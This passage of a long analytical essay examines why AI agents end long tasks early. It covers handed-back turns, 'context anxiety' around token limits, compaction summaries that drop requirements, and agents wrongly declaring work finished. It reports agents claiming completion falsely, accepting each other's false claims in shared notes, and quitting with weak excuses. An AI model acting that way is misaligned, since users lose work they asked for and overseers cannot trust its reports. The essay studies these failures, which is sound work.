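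These refusals differ from the ones excluded at the start, because a long article is not prohibited content. If the model could have written more, they count as early stops. The model may learn them directly from tuning data, since Chen and colleagues found refusals among the long-output examples too. But Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested a base model and concluded that the refusals come partly from pretraining, so tuning examples are probably not the only source.

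Some models may also stop early because they overestimate how much they have written. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to add a word count to their texts, the models that fell short of a long target tended to overstate it. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number of words requested, however many it had written. It may have copied that number from the request without estimating, so this is only weak evidence that a false count caused the stop.

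### Handing the turn back

A common rule is that a turn without a tool call ends an agent's run. Short answers alone would not end a run under this rule, because an agent can work for hours by writing one short line and a command in each turn. A progress report without a command ends the run at once, even if it is 3,000 words long. Chat examples could also teach a model to finish a piece of work, report on it and wait for the user, and that habit matters more for agents.

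In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from published papers and asked them to work through six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing their own report. The prompt named two files the agent had to write before stopping. In one clear case, Qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis, said how it could turn out to be wrong, and ended with "Ready for your next instruction." It had used four turns and about 65 seconds of a four-hour budget, had run no experiment, and scored zero.

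In another run, the same model started a forecasting job in the background, then wrote a message with a promise to check the results and a question about what to focus on next. The harness shut down the job before it saved any results. Fei and colleagues conclude that the model treated an unattended run as a chat.

Chat examples are a plausible explanation for why agents hand the turn back early. The closing phrase only makes sense if a user is there to reply, and in a chat dataset the user's next message usually follows. The first stage of the research task also closely resembles an ordinary chat request, since the agent can write a hypothesis without running anything. If this explanation is right, agents should hand the turn back most often after stages that need only text, and a reminder that no user is present should make them do it less.

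However, nobody has retrained Qwen3.7-max without such examples to see whether the behaviour goes away. A reward could teach the same habit if it came from sessions where users liked being consulted. The harness may also have contributed, since the model was running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which people often use interactively.

A run by Claude Sonnet 5 shows that similar endings can have different causes. The agent started training a model in the background, then ended its turn because a scheduling tool had returned a message that the harness would restart the agent later. The harness never did, and the agent delivered nothing. Its mistake was about how the harness worked, so a habit of consulting the user does not explain why it stopped.

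Fei and colleagues found what they call premature termination in 129 of 800 runs. The counts below are for 100 runs per model.

| Model | Harness | Runs with premature termination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Codex | 44 |
| Qwen3.7-max | Claude Code | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 6 |

The gap between Qwen3.7-max and the two Claude models cannot come from the harness alone, because all three used the same one. But the label covers any case of giving up at the first difficulty, so the counts don't measure how often agents waited for a user. An AI judge assigned the labels, and the researchers are less confident in this group than in labels based on files and logs.

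Models other than Qwen also have this habit. When GPT-5 had to build software libraries, it waited for a go-ahead it could not receive. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes ask follow-up questions when there is no user to answer, which can end the run before they produce a report. Longer answers do not fix this, since a model can write 10,000 words and then ask what to do next.

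### Long examples have the opposite effect

Supervised tuning does not in itself make models stop early, since tuning on long examples makes their outputs longer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, studied small models that other teams had tuned on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a stronger model writes before its answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the tuned models wrote more than the same models had before tuning, and their wrong answers were longer than their right ones. One model wrote "wait" 577 times and ran out of context before it gave an answer.

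The length of the traces seems to matter. The researchers compared two groups of models. One was tuned on about 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini, and the other on a similar set with much longer traces from DeepSeek-R1. The models tuned on the longer traces gave more wrong answers that just repeated themselves. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, over 60% of the wrong answers were such loops. The DeepSeek traces were also of higher quality, so length was not the only difference between the two sets.

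More recently, in *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, Do, Pham and colleagues (2026) tuned two models on 922 questions with traces from larger models. The traces had a median length of 1,480 tokens. Both models got better at reasoning over long documents, but "with a cost of overthinking".

Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the excess length partly to the training loss, which treats the stop token like any other token, although it appears only once per trace. At the end of repeated blocks, the stop token was among their models' five most likely next tokens in 87.5% of cases, but the models continued anyway. Making that token more likely shortened responses by up to half without lowering accuracy.

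The loss treats the stop token like any other token, both in tuning on long traces and in ordinary chat tuning, where models learned to stop too soon. This equal treatment therefore can't explain whether a model stops too early or too late. The length of the training examples can, since short answers produced short outputs and long traces produced long ones. This also suggests that a student model's output lengths move towards its teacher's. Bai and colleagues similarly argue that short answers arise because datasets written by existing models pass on those models' length limits. None of these comparisons shows that the student's lengths end up exactly the same as the teacher's.

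### Learning from another agent's runs

Developers also tune agents on trajectories, which are recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent's work. Each trajectory includes the teacher's decision to stop as well as its tool calls. If the teacher's runs last 20 steps on average, the average chance of stopping at each step, called the hazard, is 5%. A student agent that learned only this average would reach step 100 in fewer than 1% of its runs. A real student can also use the state of the work to decide when to stop, so it should do better, but it may fall back on the average when a job is unlike anything in the recordings.

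The way developers select trajectories can make the problem worse. If they drop every run that is too long for their training sequences, they impose a cap much like the one in the *LongWriter* experiment. Keeping only runs that pass a check removes those that stopped halfway if the check covers the whole task, but not if it covers only the first half. Developers can also filter runs for signs of context anxiety, as in a tuning experiment described in the next section.

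The teacher model's tendency to stop early may itself come from reward. If a length penalty trained the teacher to quit long tasks, a student tuned on its runs could learn to quit too, even without reinforcement learning. If its developers replaced the examples and the early stops disappeared, they could correctly conclude that the examples had caused them. But a teacher trained with a different reward would have produced different examples, so the reward would also be a cause.

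The student's *D* depends on the teacher's *R*. To test this, one could train two teachers that differ only in whether their reward includes a penalty, record their runs on the same tasks, and fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each teacher's runs. If only the copy trained on the penalised teacher's runs stopped early, the reward's effect would have reached the student through ordinary supervised training.

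## Running out of context, or believing so

Even without a habit learned from examples, a run can end because the context window is full or because the model believes it nearly is. Logs usually show whether the window was full. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, a request too long for the window returns an error. If a recent Claude model fills the window while writing, the text breaks off and the log records the full window as the reason. If the model ends its turn itself, the log records a different code, but that code is the same whether 5,000 or 500,000 tokens were left, and it doesn't show why the model stopped.

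### What a model can get wrong

Suppose a run has used *U* tokens of a window of *L* tokens, and the rest of the job needs *N* more. The job fits if

*U* + *N* ≤ *L*.

A model has only estimates of these numbers. If it wraps up whenever they imply that the job won't fit, it will sometimes stop when the job would have fitted. It may underestimate the size of the window, or overestimate how much of it has been used or how much work is left. Nobody has shown that models make this calculation, but it helps to distinguish the possible errors.

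Compaction reduces *U*, so a job can grow far beyond *L*. A model could then estimate all three numbers correctly and still be wrong to stop. Anthropic addresses this in its prompting advice for Claude 4 models, which may otherwise try to wrap up as they approach the limit, with a sample prompt saying that the harness will compact the model's history automatically, so the model should never stop a task early because of its token budget.

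Some models are given their token counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have a feature Anthropic calls context awareness. The system prompt states the total window, 200,000 tokens, and a short message after each tool call gives the tokens used and remaining. Anthropic's interface inserts these messages automatically. According to the current documentation, no other Claude model receives them.

A harness can also display a usage indicator or send a warning when the window is filling up. For newer Claude models, developers can set a task budget, which is a token allowance for the whole job with a running countdown that the model sees. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the budget as advisory, so the model may overrun it, and only a separate cap on output cuts the text off. The budget is meant to make the model finish cleanly before it reaches a hard limit, so setting it too low will produce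 early stops by design. The countdown can also understate how many tokens are left, because a follow-up message starts a fresh budget but the countdown still includes earlier turns that remain in the context.

Without any of these signals, the model has to estimate its room from the text in front of it.

### Sonnet 4.5 and the million-token window

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) is the best-known account of a model misjudging how much context it has left. Cognition had to rework Devin, its coding agent, in September 2025 because the new model behaved differently from its predecessors. As Sonnet 4.5 approached the limit of its context window, it summarised its progress and hurried to finish tasks. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed it was near the limit, "even when it had plenty of room left". Cognition called this context anxiety.

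The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. These errors are hard to reconcile with a feature that gives the model the exact count. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* (October 2025 version) also states that the model was trained to use the count to persist with a task until the very end. The model receives the count only after tool calls, so it may have been extrapolating in between, but neither company explains the mismatch.

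Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes to itself as its context window filled, which used up more of the window. In some cases it used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. It also ran many tool calls in parallel early in a session and became more cautious later.

Cognition first put a reminder at the start of the prompt. This was not enough, so it added another at the end. It then enabled the version of the model with a million-token context window, which was in beta at the time, but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens, and this worked well.

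The October 2025 documentation suggests why this helped. The total shown to the model depends on which context window the developer has enabled, and with the beta it was a million tokens. Suppose Devin has used 150,000 tokens. The message shows 50,000 remaining with the standard window and 850,000 with the larger one. Devin's cap is 200,000 in both cases, so only 50,000 are actually available. If the model estimates that it needs another 60,000, it has a reason to wrap up under the standard setting but not under the beta, where Devin's own compaction system can deal with the real limit.

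If the model stopped out of habit after a certain amount of text, this change would make no difference, because the history is equally long in both cases. Cognition's observation therefore favours the explanation that the model responds to the limit it believes it has. But Cognition doesn't report how many tasks Sonnet 4.5 left unfinished under either setting, or any runs of the same tasks with only that setting changed. It was also rewriting its prompts and rebuilding Devin at the time, and the beta could have changed more about how Anthropic served the model than the stated total. Even a careful comparison of the two settings would show only what triggers the behaviour, not how the model learned to wrap up when the count is low.

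### Later Claude models

Anthropic's engineers had the same problem with Sonnet 4.5. In a post on harnesses for long coding jobs, Anthropic reports that compaction alone did not fix it, so the harness had to clear the whole context window and start a fresh agent with written notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", so Anthropic dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further and says the behaviour was gone with Opus 4.5 in the same harness.

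The user described earlier saw Opus 4.5 often stop just before its window was full, which is consistent with the problem being "largely removed" but not "gone". The tasks and harnesses differed, and none of these reports includes counts of early stops. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Opus 4.5 does not receive the running token count today. If it never did, Anthropic's engineers changed both the model and the information it received when they switched to Opus 4.5, and the improvement could come from the absence of the count instead of better training.

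Anthropic's advice for a later model partly supports that reading. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model can occasionally suggest a new session, offer to summarise and hand off, or trim its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown where possible, or else telling the model that it has ample context left.

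If an accurate countdown makes a model trim its work, the model already has the information it needs about *U* and *L*. It may overestimate *N*, or it may have learned to finish whenever it sees a countdown, regardless of the numbers. Anthropic calls the problem rare but gives no rates, and it separately lists cases where the model announces its next command without running it.

### A puzzle with a known length

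A controlled measurement needs a task for which *N* is known in advance. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The prompt asked for every move on its own line and did not mention a token limit, so the models had to rely on their own estimate of how much they could write.

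The researchers gave six models 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from two disks to twelve. API errors reduced the results to 1,585. A judge model read each model's reasoning and looked for claims that the full answer was too long, impractical or infeasible to write out. The researchers classed a failure as anxiety-driven if the model abandoned the task with such a claim, and as capability-driven if it attempted the task and got it wrong.

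| Model | Failures classed as anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had trouble with, has one of the lowest shares. This is consistent with Cognition's finding because the two situations have little in common. The puzzle takes a single answer with no tool calls, so a model that receives a running count would not be shown a falling number. The judge also looked for doubts about the length of the answer, while Cognition described a model reacting to the end of its context window.

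Igbinedion and colleagues propose that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. To test this, they asked each model to estimate the length of its answer and divided the estimate by the actual token count. Models overestimated by about 24% where the judge had found anxiety and underestimated by 19% elsewhere.

They also compared accuracy using a regression with a separate term for each model and each number of disks, which in effect compares answers from the same model on puzzles of the same size. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower where the judge found signs of anxiety. Among correct answers, those with signs of anxiety were 2,323 tokens (54%) longer.

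### Whether the solutions fit

The failures are early stops only if the models had room to write the whole solution. The paper tries to ensure this by using puzzles whose solutions are shorter than every model's output limit. It also reports that a move takes about 25 tokens for the Claude models and 13 for the others, because they divide text into tokens differently. Multiplying the tokens per move by the number of moves gives the following solution lengths.

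| Model | Output limit | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 12 disks (4,095 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | 64,000 | about 25,600 | about 102,400 |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | about 13,300 | about 53,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | about 13,300 | about 53,200 |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | about 13,300 | about 53,200 |

The twelve-disk solution does not fit within either Claude model's token limit. If Sonnet 3.7 declined because the answer would be too long, it was right. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking would have had fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning, assuming reasoning counts toward the same limit as the answer, as it does for Claude.

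The paper also reports 2% accuracy for Sonnet 4.5 at twelve disks, but a complete solution would fit into 64,000 tokens only if a move took fewer than 16 tokens on average. Either the 2% accuracy or the figure of 25 tokens per move must therefore be wrong.

The problem at twelve disks doesn't overturn the main result. The reported accuracies imply that about 35% of Sonnet 3.7's failures were at that size. Even if the judge classed all of them as anxiety-driven, it must have given the same label to about 59% of the model's other failures. At ten disks and below, all the solutions fit comfortably.

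### What the labels measure

The solutions fit easily within the limits, which is a problem for the proposed explanation. At eight disks, a solution takes about 3,300 tokens in the non-Claude models, and the tightest limit among them is 60,000. An overestimate of 24% would make that solution about 4,100 tokens. A model would have to overestimate the length eighteenfold, or believe the limit was far lower than it is, to conclude that the answer wouldn't fit. The researchers did not ask the models what they thought the limit was.

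Another weakness is that the model made its estimates after it had finished. The researchers showed it its solution and asked how many tokens the final answer contained, so it was estimating the length of existing text rather than forecasting the work ahead. If the model had given up halfway and described the remaining moves in a sentence, it may have estimated the length of the full solution, while the true count covered only what it had written. Giving up would then have caused the overestimate rather than resulted from it. The comparison also appears to pool all the models, although the Claude models use nearly twice as many tokens per move. A different mix of models in each group could by itself shift the average error.

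The lower accuracy partly follows from how the answers were labeled. If a model writes that it won't list all the moves and then doesn't, its answer is wrong by definition. Wrong answers with signs of anxiety also used more tokens than wrong answers without them, so the models weren't giving up quickly in the failures classed as anxiety-driven. In some of those runs, the model may have worked on the puzzle for a long time, run into difficulty and only then mentioned the length.

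The detector makes quite a few mistakes. Three people labelled 50 reasoning traces, and their consensus agreed moderately with a panel of six judge models, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the people was only slightly higher, at 0.48. The panel flagged 21% of the traces in which people saw no anxiety and missed 20% of those in which they did. With a false alarm rate of 21%, the 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and the 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash are indistinguishable from zero.

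The judge also sees only what the model writes, so it misses models that give up without comment and accepts any stated reason as true. In the user's account of Opus, the models often stopped with a weak excuse, and a claim to be running out of context could be one.

Under its instructions, the judge also counts any statement that a full answer would be impractical to write out. A model might call a thousand lines of moves impractical because chat answers are normally short, even if it has no belief about a token limit. Short tuning examples would produce that habit. The percentages in the table therefore probably mix the two causes.

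A second task, finding the shortest path through a grid with obstacles, gives mixed support. The prompt asks for one short line per move, and the largest grids need about 24 moves, so there is no real risk of running out of room. Accuracy was again lower where the judge found anxiety. But the researchers tested only the raw difference, and larger grids could well produce both more mistakes and more remarks about length. Correct answers with signs of anxiety were shorter on this task but longer on the Tower of Hanoi, so the 54% increase does not hold across both tasks.

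### Tuning on traces without signs of anxiety

Igbinedion and colleagues also experimented with the training data. They collected correct solutions from several commercial models and from GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. They removed every solution with signs of anxiety and trained GPT-OSS-20B on the reasoning in the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on correct solutions without this filter, using the same amount of data. The Tower of Hanoi training examples had even numbers of disks, and the test puzzles had odd numbers. The training included no grid puzzles.

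| Test | Before tuning | Filtered traces | All correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |

At five disks, the original model solved 23 of 30 problems, the filtered copy solved 25, and the copy trained on all correct traces solved 14. The gap between the two tuned copies is unlikely to be chance, but most of it arises because training on all correct traces made the model worse. On the 5 × 5 grid, both copies improved a great deal and the filter made little difference.

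The filter may also have removed more than anxiety. In the Tower of Hanoi, correct solutions with signs of anxiety were longer than those without, so filtering probably left shorter traces. It may also have changed the mix of models the traces came from. A fairer control would match the two sets on trace length and model mix.

The tuning against anxiety lowered its detected rate from 28% to 12% at five disks and from 63% to 34% at seven. A solution for five disks has 31 moves and takes about 400 tokens, so the original model's doubts about length had little to do with any real limit. The rates fell after fairly light training, which suggests that the anxiety is a learned habit developers can change.

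At seven disks, the rate of detected anxiety nearly halved, but the model solved only one more problem out of 30. The tuned copy wrote up to 38,000 tokens on puzzles it still got wrong. Most of this model's failures at seven disks were therefore not early stops in the strict sense, because continuing wouldn't have helped.

### Models that manage their own window

Agents face a different decision when they can compact their history themselves. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) studied this in NOOA, an NVIDIA harness that lets a model replace part of its history with a summary and retrieve the original later. The researchers set context limits from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The model saw a live usage indicator, an instruction to consider compacting only when usage reached 85%, and a warning near the limit. For comparison, the researchers ran the same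 tasks with the harness compacting automatically at 80%.

One set of tasks consisted of 90 questions about US federal finances, which the agent had to answer by searching a large collection of documents. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history and continued. Across all limits, Opus compacted its history in 4% of tasks, and the others did so in 42–53%.

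Opus was right that it was close to its context limit. Its answers may still count as early stops, but only because it could have compacted its context and continued. At small limits it scored worse than when the harness compacted for it, so some of those answers were probably premature. But the study doesn't report how many were wrong, and an agent that already has the evidence it needs loses nothing by answering.

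Devoto and colleagues then removed the 85% instruction. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3's median first compaction moved from about 84% of the limit (roughly 107,000 tokens) to 29% (37,000). With a limit of 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek's moved from 83% to 40%. Opus had almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it compacted regularly, at a median of 16% of the 128,000-token limit. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

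The researchers also call this early compaction "context anxiety", but the agent keeps working instead of quitting, although it risks losing details that a summary leaves out. If the usage indicator stayed on without the instruction, the behaviour doesn't require a mistaken belief about how much context is left. Keeping the context short can be sensible, because models find information less reliably in a long history. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and the instruction in place, Kimi managed its own history, processed 41% fewer input tokens than with automatic compaction, and scored slightly higher.

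At the larger context limits, 128,000 tokens and above, compacting early seems to have lowered some models' scores. Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction. That is about seven of the 90 questions, and the researchers caution that small differences on this benchmark may not be significant. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus showed no comparable loss.

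Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi's early compaction may come from its training. Its developers used reinforcement learning with a penalty for overly long rollouts, which "may teach it to economize on tokens even when space remains". This is a conjecture, since the researchers did not train a version of Kimi without the penalty. They also don't offer a similar account of DeepSeek or Opus, which compacted early too. Whatever its cause, the habit is easy to override, since one instruction made Kimi wait until its context was more than four-fifths full.

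## Restarting from a summary

Compaction gives an agent room to continue, but anything the summary leaves out disappears from the model's input. If the summary omits a requirement, the run can end early even if the model has no tendency to stop early and doesn't misjudge its context window.

### How compaction works

Compaction often starts when the context reaches a set length, such as the 80% of the limit that Devoto and colleagues used for automatic compaction. This threshold doesn't depend on the state of the work, so compaction can start while the agent is halfway through a problem. Alternatively, the model can choose when to compact. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a command for compacting its own history at any time. Their base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used it before the limit, even when the prompt contained rules for doing so.

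A model then writes the summary, usually the same one that is doing the work. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a terminal agent in a harness where the agent summarises its own history once the context reaches a set length. Zyte, a web-scraping company, describes a harness that instead pauses the agent and hands the whole history to a cheaper model, which summarises the finished work and the next steps.

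The harness builds a new context from what it keeps. In *AutoCompact*, it keeps the original task word for word and replaces the earlier tool calls and results with the summary. Zyte's agent restarts with only the brief summary. In the version *Anthropic Context Engineering* describes, the agent continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently.

The model's next action depends only on this new context, so the model can't compare the summary with the earlier steps to find gaps. The agent can still reopen the files on disk, but only if something in the context gives it a reason to.

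Keeping the original task word for word preserves the requirements in that message. On many jobs, though, the requirements are in a file the agent opened while working, or the user added some of them later. Those are part of the history, so they stay in the context only if the harness or the summary keeps them.

### Twelve requirements, eight finished

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to build the expense tracker described in requirements.md, which lists twelve requirements. By the time the context window fills up, the agent has built eight, including login, expense entry and monthly totals, and written tests for all eight. CSV export, password reset, currency conversion and an audit log still have to be built. The harness asks for a summary, and the model writes "core features implemented, tests pass".

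Both parts of that summary are true. The eight finished features are arguably the core ones, and the tests pass because the agent hasn't written any for the other four.

After compaction, the context contains the user's one-sentence request, the summary and the source files the agent edited last. The requirements file is not included because the agent opened it at the start. The agent runs the tests and looks over the code. The tests pass and the code works, so it reports that the expense tracker is finished.

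That report would have been a plain mistake if the agent had been able to see the list, but it fits everything the agent can see without it. Suppose that 90% of the projects with such a summary really are finished. An agent that is 90% confident that this project is finished is then well calibrated, even though the project is one of the other 10%.

That makes the belief reasonable, but stopping may still be a poor decision. Opening a twelve-line file takes a few hundred tokens, while skipping it when work remains leaves the user without four features, so even a 10% chance of unfinished work is enough reason to open it. The user named the file in the request, so a careful agent would reopen it. If the user had sent the requirements as chat messages that the summary then replaced, the agent would have nothing to reopen, and stopping would be easier to defend.

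A slightly longer summary would have prevented the problem: "8 of 12 done; open: CSV export, password reset, currency conversion, audit log; full list in requirements.md". *Anthropic Context Engineering* recommends tuning compaction in a roughly similar way, by making sure the summary captures everything relevant before cutting what is superfluous.

Losses also build up, because each new summary draws on the previous one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each compaction has a 95% chance of preserving each open requirement, independently of the others. The chance that four open requirements all survive five compactions is then about 36% (0.95²⁰). Real losses are probably less independent than this, since one vague phrase such as "core features implemented" can replace all four at once.

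### When "done" gets into the notes

A false claim of completion does more damage when an agent writes it in a progress file, because it then reaches every later session instead of ending only the current run. An agent that reads the claim and has no task list that contradicts it stops working. If it also adds a line confirming the claim, the next agent sees what look like two independent reports, although the second only repeats the first.

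Suppose that each of ten sessions has a 5% chance of claiming too soon that the work is finished. If later sessions always accept the claim, the project has a 40% chance of ending early. If each session checks for itself, a false claim wastes only the session that produced it. The Opus instances that accepted each other's false claims in a shared document are an example of the first case.

An agent can also conclude that a project is done without having read that it is. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes attempts to have Claude build complete web applications over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Even Opus 4.5 fell short when given only a short instruction, such as building a clone of claude.ai. Late in a project, a new instance would often see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job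 done.

An agent that tries to work out a project's state from its files will find plenty of evidence of progress but very little evidence of what is missing, because finished features leave code, commits and passing tests, while unstarted features leave nothing.

Anthropic supplied the missing part by having the first session's agent expand the user's prompt into a list of features, each with steps for testing it. The list for the claude.ai clone had over 200 features. The agent marked every feature as failing. Later agents also had a progress file and the project's version history, and Anthropic instructed them to make incremental progress and leave the code in a clean state.

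Each feature on the list starts out marked "failing," so it counts as open until an agent changes its status. In an ordinary progress report, a feature that nobody mentions is easy to overlook. An agent can still wrongly mark a feature as passing, but it has to make that mistake separately for each feature. Anthropic introduced the list together with the other changes, so its experience doesn't show how much the list contributed by itself.

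### Fresh starts compared with compaction

The context resets that Anthropic's engineers used with Sonnet 4.5 seem to be evidence against lost memory as the cause of its early stops. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that resets made the harness slower and more complicated and used more tokens, but that the team needed them because compaction alone wasn't enough. A reset discards at least as much history as compaction does, so if lost memory caused the stops, resets shouldn't have reduced them. Anthropic attributes the difference to context anxiety, which a reset removes and compaction may not. However, the handoff may also have recorded the open work better than the compaction summary did, in which case lost memory could have contributed.

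When the team dropped the resets for Opus 4.5, an agent that lost track of the remaining work after a compaction could still find it in files on disk. A planning agent had expanded a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. Before each round, a building agent and a second agent that checked its work agreed on how to test the result. They communicated through files, and the agreement for the third round alone had 27 criteria.

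A record of open work can also have too little detail from the start. When the team gave the building agent the raw prompt without a planner, it began coding without writing a specification and built fewer features. To an observer, this would look much like a stop after a bad summary, even if no compaction had occurred.

### What models leave out of their own notes

Cognition also tested whether the notes that Sonnet 4.5 wrote to itself could replace part of Devin's memory system. When the company relied on them without Devin's own compaction and summarisation, performance got worse. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Cognition reported that the model didn't recognise the gaps in its knowledge.

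The expense tracker example depends on the task being paraphrased, since a paraphrase can turn a list of twelve items into a description that eight of them satisfy. But Cognition reports a general drop in performance and doesn't say how often the agent stopped early. It also thinks better prompting would very likely improve the notes. *Anthropic Context Engineering* gives a more encouraging example, in which a Claude agent playing Pokémon kept track of its objectives, the regions it had explored and its combat strategies across context resets, over thousands of game steps.

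On shorter tasks, summaries seem to do little harm. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software projects. The model fixed 30.4% of them with its full history and 28.8% when the harness forced compaction at 16,000 tokens. The issue description stays in the context word for word, and it usually concerns a single problem, so there is no long list of requirements to lose. The scores don't show whether the few extra failures came from stopping early.

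The researchers then trained the agent to choose when to compact and what to keep, which raised the pass rate to 39.6%. When they ignored the trained model's compaction calls and kept its full history, the pass rate dropped. Compaction can therefore help an agent by removing outdated material, as long as the summary keeps the information needed for the next steps.

Their training targeted two further problems. An agent may compact too soon, while it still needs the details. It may also write a good summary and then ignore it, for example by repeating a search whose result is already in the summary, which makes the run longer.

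### When lost memory makes runs longer

The clearest case of longer runs comes from the training of T1, a terminal agent from Tencent. In one series of runs, the requested summary was too long for the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness used a short fragment of the history instead. According to Yang and colleagues, the agents then repeated work they had already done. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limits.

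These runs did not become shorter, which suggests that not every loss of memory makes agents stop early. This is probably because the agents had lost the record of what they had already done but still had the task instruction, which described what they had to deliver.

Turn counts are only loose evidence for this, though. In T1's main training run, the average also rose from about 10 turns to 21 while the agent passed more tests, so longer runs can mean more useful work. Yang and colleagues make the same point and advise checking what an agent remembers after compaction before changing the reward. They don't compare otherwise identical runs with working and failed summaries, and some runs could have ended early even though the average was 30 turns.

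An incomplete summary can make an agent stop early or work longer than necessary, depending on what is missing. If the summary omits unfinished work, the agent sees only what it has done and may stop. If it omits finished work, the agent sees only the assignment and may start over. If it omits both, what the agent does depends largely on what it finds in the files. It can easily find code it has written, but a search that found nothing or a fix that didn't work may leave no trace, so the agent may repeat it. If this explanation is right, bad summaries should cut short mainly jobs with a long list of things to build, and prolong mainly jobs that involve mostly searching and debugging.

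### What this explanation predicts

If summaries cause early stops, a model should be more likely to stop just after a compaction, and this increase should disappear when the harness puts the full task list back into the context. The timing alone is weak evidence because compaction happens late in a run, when more of the work is finished and the context window has been nearly full, so the model might stop then for other reasons. Restoring the list is more informative because it gives the model information about the remaining work without giving it more space in the context window.

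The restored list has to contain the actual requirements, because a general reminder to be thorough might also keep an agent working without showing that missing information had caused the stop. If an agent still quits with all twelve requirements and their status in its context, a bad summary is not enough to explain why.

Some of the early stops described above already fail this test. Qwen3.7-max handed back its research task after about a minute, far too soon for compaction to be a likely cause. When the Opus models stopped right after noting that the user's criterion wasn't met, the information they needed was still in the context.

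## Mistaking unfinished work for finished work

In the expense tracker example, the agent couldn't see the four open features after compaction. An agent can also have the whole list in its context and still wrongly conclude that the work is complete, for example after writing code for every requirement but never running some of it. This can happen without a drive to stop or a habit of brevity. The model repeatedly judges whether it has finished, and a single wrong decision to stop ends the run.

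### The cost of one mistake

Suppose an agent stops early only when it wrongly concludes that it has finished, and has a 1% chance of doing so at each step. It would abandon about 87% of its 200-step jobs. Suppose it also makes the opposite mistake equally often, so that once the work is finished it has a 1% chance at each step of not noticing. This would waste only a hundredth of a step on average, because the agent can correct itself at the next step. Equal error rates would therefore lead to many abandoned jobs and almost no visible overruns.

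More generally, if an agent fails to notice finished work with probability *g* at each step, it wastes *g*/(1 − *g*) steps on average, which is only one step even at *g* = 50%. But to finish 90% of its 200-step jobs, it can stop too soon at most about once in 1,900 steps. A sensible agent would therefore lean towards continuing. If stopping too soon is a hundred times as bad for the user as one more check, and the check would reveal any missing work, the agent should stop only when the probability that the work is finished is above 99%.

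These figures are based on an independent chance of error at every step. Real agents probably consider stopping mainly at natural breaks, such as after a test run. With ten such breaks and a 1% error at each, 90% of runs would avoid stopping early. If agents made a second check before stopping, and its errors were independent of the first, 98% of 200-step runs would avoid stopping early. A second check would help much less if the model had misread a requirement, because it would probably misread it the same way again.

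A length penalty could also make models stop early more often on longer jobs, so we need direct evidence of how well models judge their progress to support the explanation that they mistake unfinished work for finished work.

### Reports of success with nothing done

Chen, Fang and colleagues tested this in a simulated house in *Done, But Not Sure* (2026). An agent saw one first-person image per step and had to complete a task, such as turning on a lamp, within 5 to 40 steps. The agent was not told whether its actions had worked. To succeed, it had to reach the goal and then end the episode with a correct report, so the researchers could separate doing the task from recognising that it was done.

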